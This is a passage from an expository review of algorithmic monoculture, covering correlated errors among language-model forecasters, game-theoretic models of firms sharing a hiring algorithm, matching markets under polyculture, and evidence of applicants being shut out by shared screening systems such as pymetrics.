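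Copies of a single model are the extreme case. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet in a simulated market. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single copy 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of five to 40 copies did no better. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions rather than future events, so the errors may have been more alike than they would be in a real market.

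Models from four different families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM) had an average error correlation of 0.40, which would make ten of them worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues also traced part of the similarity to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kind of answer that people or other models rate highly. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 67.9 to 78.1 per cent, so each copy was better on its own, but combining copies could correct fewer errors.

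Discussion between models seems to follow the same pattern. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), groups of different models became more accurate after exchanging views, but groups of copies of the same model did not.

But models from different makers can still make similar errors, as they did on the question-answering tests. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks between February and November 2026. Zhang, who was testing a private trading system, counted only the days on which all three models said "buy" or "sell" about a stock. On those days, all three said "buy" about 97 per cent of the time in calm markets and 96 per cent after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96. The majority was right 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60.1 per cent for the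 average model. Leaving out the days on which any model said "hold" probably makes the models look more alike than they were.

### Adding models to a human forecast

Organisations often already have a forecast from a market or a panel of people. A model can improve it even if the model is much less accurate. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, explain why by moving the existing forecast part of the way towards the model's:

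combined forecast = existing forecast + λ × (model's forecast − existing forecast)

If a market says 70 per cent, a model says 55 per cent and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67 per cent. Let d be the model's forecast minus the existing one, and e the existing forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). The combined forecast's expected squared error is then:

average of e² + 2λ × average of de + λ² × average of d²

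This is lowest when λ equals minus the average of de, divided by the average of d². A positive λ helps only if the average of de is negative, meaning that the model tends to be lower than the existing forecast when that forecast is too high, and higher when it is too low. Neither the model's accuracy nor the size of the disagreement is enough alone to show whether adding the model helps.

Tiwari and colleagues combined existing forecasts on 4,974 questions with forecasts from four open models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The existing forecasts came from prediction markets, panels of people and statistical methods. The best model's Brier score was 25 per cent worse than that of the existing forecasts, yet adding the models reduced the existing forecasts' error by 3.35 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 4.9). The models changed the forecast less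 when many people had taken part, perhaps because a large crowd already has most of the information a model can add.

*ForecastGym* gives a case where the models added nothing. It blended the mean of its four models with a market price.

| Weight on the models | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 (market alone) | 0.176 |
| 0.2 | 0.179 |
| 0.5 | 0.189 |
| 1 (models alone) | 0.219 |

These scores fit the formula only if the average of de is slightly positive. On average, the models differed from the market slightly more in the wrong direction than in the right one, so giving them any positive weight would not have helped.

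Models, like people, should answer before they see anyone else's forecast. In Tiwari and colleagues' test, a model could add only about half as much to an existing forecast if it saw that forecast first. Schoenegger and colleagues found that models' own forecasts became 17 to 28 per cent more accurate after the models saw the median human forecast, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). These findings are compatible, because a model that moves towards a good crowd becomes more accurate but has less to add to the crowd's forecast. The same paper cites Abels and Lenaerts (2025), who found that mixed groups of two to 16 members beat groups of only people or only models. The models were more accurate individually, and the people were more diverse.

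### Do models' errors pass into human forecasts?

People who consult the same models may start to make the same mistakes. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the forecasters' combined prediction before November 2022 with the first one recorded after 1 February 2023. If people had absorbed the models' errors, the combined prediction should have moved towards the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

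The human predictions moved in that direction, with a correlation of 0.20, but they were also moving towards the truth as news came in. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that people had moved only 2.3 per cent of the way towards the models' forecasts. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.3 per cent, so the effect could be zero. Spiro calculated that the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

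The timing also limits what this test can show. The second prediction dates from about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters could have relied on it much, and the three models Spiro used did not exist yet. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy a model, because their combined predictions on the 568 questions had a Brier score of 0.084, about half that of the best model.

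Spiro also compared people's and models' errors by type of question. Before ChatGPT, both overestimated the chance of technological events by 25 percentage points on average, and their biases across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models had learned human biases from human writing. If so, a forecaster who asks a model for a second opinion may get an answer with the same bias as their own. But the technology figure rests on only 16 questions, and both sets of biases were calculated from the same outcomes. If unusually few of those events happened, people and models would both seem to have overestimated their chances, even if the models had not learned human biases. After ChatGPT the correlation fell to −0.28, but this change was not statistically significant.

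The evidence that models help individual forecasters is better. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a preregistered study in which people made more accurate forecasts with an AI assistant, even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. This does not show whether the average of many assisted forecasts improves. If everyone uses the same assistant, each forecast can get better while the errors become more correlated, as happened when people saw one another's guesses.

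## Can everyone using the same, more accurate algorithm make decisions worse?

Firms that hire with the same algorithm tend to make the same mistakes, as do forecasters who consult the same AI assistant. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that these firms can end up hiring worse people than they would have with their own recruiters, even when the algorithm works as well as promised and ranks applicants better than any firm's recruiters do.

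### Two firms and three candidates

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates and hires the highest-ranked person still available, who always accepts. A firm can make its own ranking or use a vendor's, which is available to both firms. The mistakes in the firms' own rankings are unrelated. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same list with the same mistakes.

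Suppose Ada is worth 1 to either firm, Bo 0.5 and Cy 0, but the firms don't know which candidate is which. Their rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings. A ranking's probability is divided by a number φ for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order, so a higher φ means more accurate rankings. When φ is 1, every ranking is equally likely, and as φ grows, the correct ranking becomes almost certain. Here φ is 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the shared one.

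| Ranking, best first | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability if private (φ = 2) | Probability if shared (φ = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Bo, Cy | 0 | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| Bo, Ada, Cy | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ada, Cy, Bo | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Bo, Cy, Ada | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Cy, Ada, Bo | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Cy, Bo, Ada | 3 | 4.8% | 3.9% |

The next table gives the expected value of the person a firm hires. The last column averages the other two, since each firm is equally likely to go first.

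| Who uses the shared ranking | If the firm hires first | If it hires second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 0.739 | 0.500 | 0.619 |
| Only its rival | 0.714 | 0.513 | 0.614 |
| Only this firm | 0.739 | 0.543 | 0.641 |
| Neither | 0.714 | 0.527 | 0.621 |

A firm gains by using the shared ranking whatever its rival does. It gets 0.619 instead of 0.614 if the rival uses it too, and 0.641 instead of 0.621 if the rival does not. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 0.619 each, slightly less than the 0.621 each would have had if the vendor had never offered it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

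The shared ranking helps the firm that hires first and hurts the one that hires second. If the second firm uses the same list, it has to take the runner-up, whose expected value in this example is 0.5 no matter how accurate the list is. If it uses its own ranking, its first choice has a 56 per cent chance of still being available.

The best arrangement is for one firm to use the shared ranking and the other its own. The two hires are then worth 1.254 in total, compared with 1.242 if neither firm uses the shared ranking and 1.239 if both do. But the firm using its own ranking would get only 0.614 and could raise this to 0.619 by switching to the shared one, so the arrangement does not last.

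### The two conditions and the proof

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that sharing a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse whenever the rankings meet two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people at the top, the top person on either ranking is worth more, on average, than the second person on that ranking. Equivalently, a firm hiring second would rather use its own ranking than share an equally accurate one with its rival.

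Under the same condition, a committee that wants to hire two people should hire the person at the top of its list, then rank the remaining candidates afresh and hire whoever comes top, rather than take the runner-up from the first list. In the example, with an accuracy of 2, the runner-up is worth 0.5 on average and the winner of a fresh ranking is worth 0.527.

The second condition is that a firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because that firm is more likely to leave Ada available. In the example, a firm that hires second with its own ranking expects 0.527 if its rival used a private ranking and 0.513 if its rival used the shared one.

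The proof raises the accuracy of the shared ranking step by step while the private rankings stay as they are:

1. If the shared ranking is only as accurate as a private one, a firm whose rival uses it prefers its own ranking, by the first condition.
2. If the shared ranking is nearly perfect, the firm prefers to use it too. Somewhere in between is a crossover at which it is indifferent.
3. At the crossover, sharing gives the firm exactly what it would get by using its own ranking against a rival with the shared one. By the second condition, this is less than it would get if both firms used private rankings.
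4. If the shared ranking is slightly more accurate than at the crossover, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, and both are still worse off than with private rankings.

In the example, the crossover comes at an accuracy of about 2.14. The loss is largest just above it, where each firm gets 0.616 instead of 0.621, and disappears at about 2.22. A shared ranking more accurate than that leaves both firms better off than if neither had used it. The theorem shows only that for any accuracy of the private rankings, some more accurate shared ranking makes hiring worse, not that better algorithms generally do.

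### How often it happens and how much it costs

Mallows rankings always meet both conditions, whatever the candidates are worth. But the size of the gaps between candidates has no effect in the model, so a firm is as likely to confuse a brilliant candidate with the next best as to confuse two nearly identical ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore advise caution with it.

In a more realistic model, a firm estimates each candidate's value with some random error and ranks the estimates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that both conditions hold for three candidates if the errors follow a normal distribution or a Laplacian one, which produces large errors more often. With more candidates the result can reverse. In one case with 15 candidates and Laplacian errors, the firm hiring second did better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own. Perhaps this is because, when two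 independent lists disagree about who is best, each list's top candidate may be there because of a lucky error, and the runner-up may be a safer choice.

Sharing a ranking makes no difference under the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top by choosing each person from those remaining, with a probability that depends on that person's value. Choosing the runner-up therefore works the same way as choosing a winner from a pool without the first person. A fresh ranking of the remaining people does no better than the old one, so each firm should use the most accurate ranking it can get.

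The known losses are small. In the example, each firm loses 0.2 per cent. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example with normal errors and three candidates whose values are spread evenly around zero, the loss is about 4 per cent. In another of their examples, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the shared ranking and 0.552 without it. A firm could hardly notice such a loss, because it sees only its own hires and would do even worse if it alone gave up the algorithm.

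The relative loss can be much larger if some people cost more in wages than they produce. For this situation, Kleinberg and Raghavan construct cases in which the best arrangement makes money in total but the one the firms choose loses money.

### The price of anarchy

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove a limit on how much total value can be lost when each firm chooses for itself. (The Kleinberg of the 2021 paper is Jon Kleinberg.) In a broader version of the two-firm model, the best achievable total is never more than twice the total the firms reach by choosing for themselves. The price of anarchy is the worst-case ratio of these two totals. The broader version allows any number of firms, each hiring one person, and any number of shared and private rankings, and different firms may have access to different rankings.

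The proof compares the best arrangement with an equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its ranking. Suppose the people hired under the best arrangement are worth 100 in total. In the equilibrium, some of them may already have been hired by the time the firm that would have got them chooses. If those people are worth 60, the equilibrium is worth at least 60, because firms have hired all of them. If they are worth only 40, the other people, worth 60, are still available when their firm's turn comes. By switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement, each firm could do at least as well on average as if it hired its person whenever that person was still available. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least 60 between them. The guarantee is lowest, at 50, when the split is even.

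This argument depends on several assumptions:

- Every candidate is worth the same to every firm, and nobody is worth less than nothing.
- Different rankings make independent mistakes, though firms that use the same one share all of its mistakes.
- Each ranking is "stochastically consistent". If two candidates occupy two given places and everyone else's place is fixed, the better one must be at least as likely to have the higher place.

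Mallows rankings meet the last condition, and so do estimates with independent normal or Laplacian errors of the same size for everyone. But an algorithm that systematically underrates some group of people may not. Without any such condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. A limited violation loosens the bound. For example, if the right order is always at least 80 per cent as likely as the wrong one, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/0.8², or about 2.6.

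Hedden and Raghavan take the bound to mean that monoculture does only modest harm as long as firms can choose, since a firm that would benefit from independent information will get it. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues are also reassured. In the example with Ada, Bo and Cy, the price of anarchy is only about 1.01.

But a factor of two is a weak guarantee. In the same example, hiring two people at random would give an average total value of 1, while the best use of the available rankings gives 1.254. The bound guarantees only half of that, 0.627, which is worse than hiring at random. It also compares the firms only with the best they could do using the available rankings, so if all of those are poor, the firms can come close to the benchmark and still hire badly.

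In theory, losses can come close to the limit. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues construct an extreme case. In a small version of it, ten firms choose among 1,024 candidates, of whom one is worth 1, another 0.8 and the rest nothing. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and everyone else in random order. Another always puts both valuable candidates somewhere in its top ten, in random order. If all ten firms use the second ranking, they hire both valuable candidates, for a total of 1.8. If all ten use the first, they hire the best candidate and almost certainly miss the other, for a total of about 1.

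Yet when every firm uses the first ranking, none gains by switching alone. Each has a one in ten chance of going first and hiring the best candidate, so its expected value is 0.1, compared with 0.098 if it switched. Both rankings are shared, so this loss comes from each firm acting in its own interest, not from monoculture. The bound covers this kind of loss too.

### Competing for the same interviews

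In these models, a firm that loses its favourite takes the next person on its list. Real firms usually have to interview people first, and they cannot interview everyone. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, study firms that see the same algorithm's scores, which give each applicant's chance of passing an interview.

Suppose two firms can each interview one person, and the two best applicants would pass with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Suppose also that an applicant who passes one firm's interview would pass the other's. If both firms interview the first applicant, they make 0.9 hires between them on average. If one firm interviews the second applicant instead, they make 1.5. The firm that switches also gains, because it hires someone 60 per cent of the time instead of 45 per cent.

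Baek and colleagues find that firms that consider their competitors spread out in this way, sometimes interviewing the top tenth of applicants and the third tenth but not the second. When each firm can interview only a few people, spreading out can multiply the number of hires by almost the number of firms, and the price of anarchy approaches 1. The total value here is the number of jobs filled, so the result doesn't measure the quality of the people hired.

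To choose well, a firm needs to know how many other firms are interviewing each applicant. Baek and colleagues show that it would need hundreds of past cases to work this out from its own records. They conclude that hiring platforms should publish these numbers, because otherwise firms will probably all go after the top scorers.

If firms leave such decisions to AI models, avoiding each other may become harder. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as to name a city, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from another participant. Two people gave the same answer 4 per cent of the time, two different models 8 per cent, and two copies of the same model 27 per cent. The models' written reasoning identified obscure answers as the better choice, but copies often chose the same one. When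 the researchers told the models to write a long list and pick from it at random, copies matched only 12 per cent of the time. Naming cities is very different from hiring, but firms using copies of the same model would face the same difficulty in making different choices.

### A market with many firms

Separate rankings help only a little with two firms, but Peng and Garg show that the benefit can become very large with many. In their market, each applicant has a true value, and each firm sees a score equal to that value plus noise. The noise is the same for every firm under monoculture and independent under polyculture. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and applicants differ at random in which firms they prefer.

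Peng and Garg study the market's stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. Each firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above its cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. The cutoffs settle at the level that exactly fills the jobs. Because the firms in this market are alike, they all have the same cutoff.

Ballestero and colleagues give an example with two firms that have jobs for half of the applicants. Half of the applicants are highly productive (value 1) and half are not (value 0). Each score is an applicant's value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If both firms judge applicants by their CVs, each applicant has one score, the cutoff is 0.5, and 69 per cent of the people hired are highly productive. If one firm reads CVs and the other reads equally informative cover letters, 73 per cent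 are. Applicants then have two chances to pass, so the cutoff has to rise to about 1.05 to keep the number of hires the same.

Under polyculture, an applicant gets a job if their highest score is above the cutoff. Peng and Garg prove that, under the right conditions, the market comes closer to hiring only the best applicants as the number of firms grows, though judging people by their best score instead of their average seems risky. This holds even if the firms share no information and each firm's scores are much noisier than a shared algorithm's, because a shared algorithm makes the same mistakes however many firms use it.

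To see why, suppose Ada's true value is now 0.6 and Bo's is 0.4, and that noise is equally likely to move a score by any amount up to 0.5 in either direction. On a single score, Bo beats Ada 32 per cent of the time. If each gets scores from five firms, Bo's highest score beats Ada's 14 per cent of the time, and with 25 firms only 0.2 per cent of the time. With enough scores, noise will raise at least one of each person's scores by nearly 0.5. Their best scores are then close to 1.1 and 0.9, which differ by the same 0.2 as their true values.

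### Noise with heavy tails

This argument works only if the largest of many errors is predictable. That holds for uniform noise, which has a strict maximum, and for normal noise, where very large errors are extremely rare. It fails if the noise has a heavy tail, which means that enormous errors are rare but still common enough to make the largest one unpredictable. In *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg prove that with such noise a market with many firms ends up giving everyone the same chance of a job, whatever their true value.

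Suppose the chance that a firm overrates someone by more than x points is 1/x², for any x above 1, and Ada is one point better than Bo. If the cutoff is three points above Bo's true value, he passes 11 per cent of the time and Ada 25 per cent, so she is more than twice as likely to pass. But with many firms, each applicant has many chances to be greatly overrated, and the cutoff has to rise to keep the number of hires the same. If it is 100 points above Bo's value, nearly everyone hired has been vastly overrated by one firm, and Ada is only about 2 per cent more likely to pass than Bo.

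The exponential and Gumbel distributions lie between the two extremes. In Peng and Garg's simulations with exponential noise, adding firms hardly changes who gets a job. Gumbel noise produces the Plackett-Luce rankings, for which Kleinberg and Raghavan found that sharing an algorithm has no effect. Their one reversal came from the Laplacian distribution, whose upper tail is exponential. So in both models, separate evaluations help most when large errors are very rare. Data are needed to tell whether real hiring scores are like that, and an employer's occasional large errors may matter more than its usual accuracy.

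The 2024 paper also relaxes some other assumptions. Firms may differ in size and applicants may have any preferences among them, provided no firm has too large a share of the jobs. Similar results hold for a large group of firms that agree about what makes a good applicant, even if the rest of the market does not.

### When the separate scores are not independent

Hedden and Raghavan object that both models implausibly assume that separate evaluators make independent errors. Hiring managers tend to share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating those with a foreign accent. Different algorithms often use the same CVs and LinkedIn profiles.

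Peng and Garg's theorem implies that a market with many firms can remove the noise specific to each firm, but noise that all the firms share affects the market's choices as if it were true value. If any two firms' noise has a correlation of ρ, the market therefore chooses as well as a single algorithm whose noise variance is ρ times that of one firm. Averaging many firms' estimates has the same limit.

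In the example with the highly productive applicants, independent scores from a very large number of firms would raise the share of hires who are highly productive from 69 to 100 per cent. With a correlation of 0.65, which Kim and colleagues found for typical pairs of models rating résumés, the share would rise to only 73 per cent. That correlation is probably an overestimate, but if it were right, a shared algorithm with a typical error a fifth smaller than the firms' own would do as well as any number of firms judging separately.

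Peng and Garg tested their theory with scores from real models, whose errors need not be independent. They used American survey data to train 45 simple models to predict from two characteristics whether a person in Texas had a high income. They treated 13,593 people as applicants to five firms with 1,000 jobs each, and counted a hire as correct if the person had a high income. They drew 50 sets of five models with similar accuracy from the 20 most accurate models.

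| | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Five different models beat every one of the five used alone | 47 of 50 sets | 19 of 50 sets |
| Five different models beat the average of the five used alone | Not given | 44 of 50 sets |

In each set, Peng and Garg compared a market where every firm used a different model with five markets where all the firms used the same one. Polyculture nearly always won in Texas, but in California it usually lost to at least one of the shared models. They suggest that the noise there may not have had the light tails that the theorem requires. The comparison is also demanding because it includes the best of the five models, which firms could not have identified for certain in advance. Polyculture usually beat the average model in California too.

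### What applicants gain and lose

Applicants may prefer the shared algorithm. Under monoculture, an applicant who passes one firm's cutoff passes them all, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. Under polyculture, an applicant may get an offer from a less preferred firm but not from their favourite. The table shows this for the two firms that read either the same CVs or different documents.

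| Applicant | Any job, same information | First choice, same information | Any job, different information | First choice, different information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly productive | 69% | 69% | 73% | 48% |
| Less productive | 31% | 31% | 27% | 15% |

About 63 per cent of the people hired get their first choice when the firms use different information, compared with all of them when the firms use the same information. The number of people without a job is the same in both cases because the number of jobs is fixed, but different people go without.

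A highly productive applicant therefore has a better chance of getting a job at their favourite firm under monoculture, but a worse chance of getting any job at all. Someone who could not afford to be unemployed might prefer polyculture. Peng and Garg prove that with light-tailed noise and enough firms, some good applicants always face this trade-off. They also prove that if the shared score is as accurate as the separate ones, every applicant is at least as likely to get their first choice under monoculture. If the separate scores were much more accurate, the best applicants could have a better chance under polyculture of getting both their first choice and a job at all.

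Economists have found a similar result in school admissions. When schools use lotteries to choose among pupils, giving each child a single lottery number gets more children into their first choice than giving them a separate number at each school. Hedden and Raghavan add that a job applicant with offers from every firm may be able to bargain for higher wages. That would benefit workers at the firms' expense without improving hiring.

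In practice, most applicants want to work for the same few firms. Peng and Garg simulated markets with 1,000 applicants and ten firms, varying how alike the applicants' preferences were. As preferences became more alike, fewer applicants got their first choice under either monoculture or polyculture, because the popular firms had a limited number of jobs. But applicants still got firms they ranked higher on average under monoculture, and firms still hired better applicants under polyculture.

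### Unequal numbers of applications

All these results assume that everyone applies to every firm. Under monoculture, the number of applications hardly matters, because an applicant who passes the cutoff needs to apply only to their favourite firm, and one who doesn't pass gains nothing by applying to more. Under polyculture, every application is another chance of a high score. Someone with a 30 per cent chance of passing each firm's cutoff who applies to two firms has a 51 per cent chance of a job, while a weaker applicant with a 10 per cent chance at each firm who applies to 15 has a 79 per cent chance.

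People differ widely in how often they apply. Peng and Garg cite figures showing that in 2021–22, students who sent 15 or more applications to American colleges through the Common App, a shared application system, were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Some colleges charged up to $100 per application. Polyculture would then favour students whose families can pay for more applications.

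Polyculture, in which firms or colleges evaluate applicants separately, also loses some of its benefit for them when some people apply to many more places than others, because they can no longer tell a strong applicant who applied twice from a weaker one who applied 15 times. In Peng and Garg's simulations, unequal numbers of applications reduced the quality of the people hired more under polyculture than under monoculture. Organisations that want the benefit of separate evaluations therefore have a reason to even out the number of applications, for example by charging lower fees or limiting how many each person can send.

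Applicants can also have unequal chances when they all send the same number of applications. If two firms' scores agree less closely for one group than for another, applicants in that group who are rejected by one firm have a better chance at the other. Suppose each firm's cutoff passes 30 per cent of each group. If the firms' scores are identical for the first group and independent for the second, 30 per cent of the first group and 51 per cent of the second get at least one offer, though the groups are equally able and each firm treats them alike. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) shows that such differences can increase inequality between groups even when there are only a few firms.

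## Does a shared algorithm shut the same people out everywhere?

An applicant rejected by one firm can usually try another. But if the other firms use the same algorithm on the same information, they will probably reject that person for the same reason. Systemic exclusion occurs when every organisation a person applies to rejects them. Critics of monoculture raise this objection more often than the objection that it leads firms to hire worse people.

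Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman warned in 2022 of "algorithmic leviathans", as Hedden and Raghavan recount. An employer who arbitrarily rejects everyone from one college does limited harm, because other employers will still consider them. If a whole industry uses software with the same rule, no employer in that industry will. Creel and Hellman object to this even when the excluded people do not share a race, gender or other social group, and they suggest making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending. Hedden and Raghavan also cite the case of Kyle Behm, from a book by Cathy O'Neil. Firm after firm rejected him, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

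Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Picking on the Same Person* that being turned down for one job is not an injustice if others are open, but that someone shut out of all of them cannot choose an occupation or take part in society as an equal. They also worry about firms whose algorithms are merely similar, because they share training data or were built on the same underlying model. HireVue, which sells hiring software, had 700 client companies in 2021, including more than 30 of the 100 largest in the United States.

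### Comparing rejections with chance

Even if firms decide independently, some people will be rejected everywhere by bad luck. Researchers therefore compare the share of people whom every firm rejects with the share that independent decisions would produce. Suppose ten strong candidates apply to three firms, and each firm wrongly rejects two of them. If all three reject the same two, 20 per cent of the candidates are excluded. If each firm rejects a different pair, nobody is. Independent decisions would exclude 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, on average. Every firm has the same error rate in all three cases, so checking the firms one at a time would not reveal the difference.

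Bommasani, Creel and colleagues divide one figure by the other:

exclusion ratio = share of people whom every organisation rejects / product of the organisations' rejection rates

Independent decisions would give a ratio of 1. In the example, the ratio is 25 when the firms reject the same two candidates and 0 when they reject different ones.

The ratio is hard to compare between markets because it depends on what share of applicants each organisation rejects. If two firms each reject half of their applicants and their decisions have a correlation of 0.3, the ratio is 1.3. If each rejects a tenth, the same correlation gives a ratio of 3.7. The ratio also depends on what counts as a rejection. Some researchers count only mistakes, which requires knowing the right answer, while others count every rejection, including deserved ones.

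### Systems that fail the same people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested whether sharing training data leads models to fail the same people. In one experiment they trained models to predict whether people in American census data had a job, how high their income was and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from one shared sample or from separate samples drawn from the same source. The models were about equally accurate either way, but those that shared a sample generally failed the same individuals more often. The ratio for racial groups stayed near 1, so an audit that only compared races would have missed most of this.

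The researchers expected programs adapted from a shared model to fail the same people more often than programs trained from scratch. The results were mixed, and among programs that judged photographs of celebrities, those trained from scratch failed the same people more often.

The same pattern appears in commercial products. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, used a three-year audit of systems that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other businesses. The systems recognise spoken commands, identify emotions in faces, or classify text as positive or negative. For each of 11 datasets, Toups and colleagues counted the cases that all three competing systems got wrong. The table compares the results for four of the datasets with the product of the three error rates, which is the figure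 expected if the systems erred independently.

| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Positive or negative text (YELP) | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

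In all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Often about half of the cases the best system got wrong were ones that both competitors also got wrong, so someone the best system failed had roughly an even chance of finding a competitor that worked.

Improvements to individual systems did little for people whom every system had failed. When a system improved from one year to the next, on average only 10 per cent of the errors it corrected were cases that both competitors also got wrong, although such cases made up 27 per cent of its earlier errors. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 303 errors in the WAIMAI dataset, and at least one competitor had already been right in every case.

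Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for how hard each case was, because a case that is hard for one kind of judge may be easy for another. For example, they had no difficulty labelling the faces that all three systems got wrong.

Separate human judges can also fail the same people. Toups and colleagues compared models that diagnose skin conditions from photographs with board-certified dermatologists, and found that the dermatologists were more likely to be all right or all wrong about the same image. But the models agreed with one another more on images of darker skin than of lighter skin, while the dermatologists' agreement did not depend on skin tone. A patient with darker skin would therefore gain less than others from asking a second model.

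### Twenty firms reading the same résumés

Kim and colleagues simulated the first stage of hiring with the 20 language models and 60 résumés from their study of shared errors. In each simulated market, up to 20 firms advertised the same job, ranked the résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, the chance that a given applicant would get no interview would be 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3 per cent. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. Five or six firms choosing at random would exclude about the same share.

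If all the firms used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75 per cent. Using different models greatly reduced this exclusion, though independent decisions would have reduced it much more. Firms that all used models from one company, or the newest model from each company, excluded somewhat more people than firms with randomly chosen models.

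But the random firms are a strange standard, because they ignore the résumés. If 20 firms judged every applicant perfectly for the same job, they would all choose the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75 per cent. Kim and colleagues accept that some exclusion may be reasonable when a résumé is a poor fit. Their 20 per cent figure is evidence that the models agree about whom to leave out, but it doesn't measure how many of those people deserved an interview.

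Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested a larger and more varied set of models and found less cause for concern. They ran 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions for each. The models were similar, but systematic exclusion with no recourse was rare. Even a single model gave somewhat different predictions when the wording of the instructions changed, so two firms that buy the same model may not reject exactly the same people.

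The two results do not necessarily conflict. The number of people rejected by every model depends on how many models there are and how many people each accepts, and interviewing only a quarter of applicants makes exclusion likely. Measuring the size of the problem for real applicants therefore requires data from real hiring decisions.

### One vendor and three million applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed.

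For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored 0.5 or more. On average, it recommended 58.2 per cent of a position's applicants. Employers usually rejected the rest without anyone reading their applications, though the researchers could not see the final hiring decisions.

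Most clients had their own model, so this was not monoculture in the strict sense. Only 42 models served more than one company, and few applicants were scored by the same model at two employers. But pymetrics kept applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them, so different models scored them on the same data. One bad session could affect every application a person made through pymetrics in that period.

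Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of its applicants, the average rate, these figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. The paper calculates its baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed share of people with no recommendation was higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

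The figure for ten applications is based on very few people. About 84 per cent of applicants applied only once through pymetrics, and only 522 applied exactly ten times, so 4 per cent is about 21 people. People who apply ten times may also be unusual, because those who find a job stop applying and those who keep failing may continue. The figure for four applications is much more reliable, since it is based on 35,712 people.

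Economists usually cannot tell whether people who got no recommendations would have got one by applying elsewhere, because they see only the applications that people actually sent. But pymetrics' models always give the same score to the same game results, so the researchers could test this. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with all its applicable models. This worked for 939 applicants and 495 models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models, about 11 per cent of the total.

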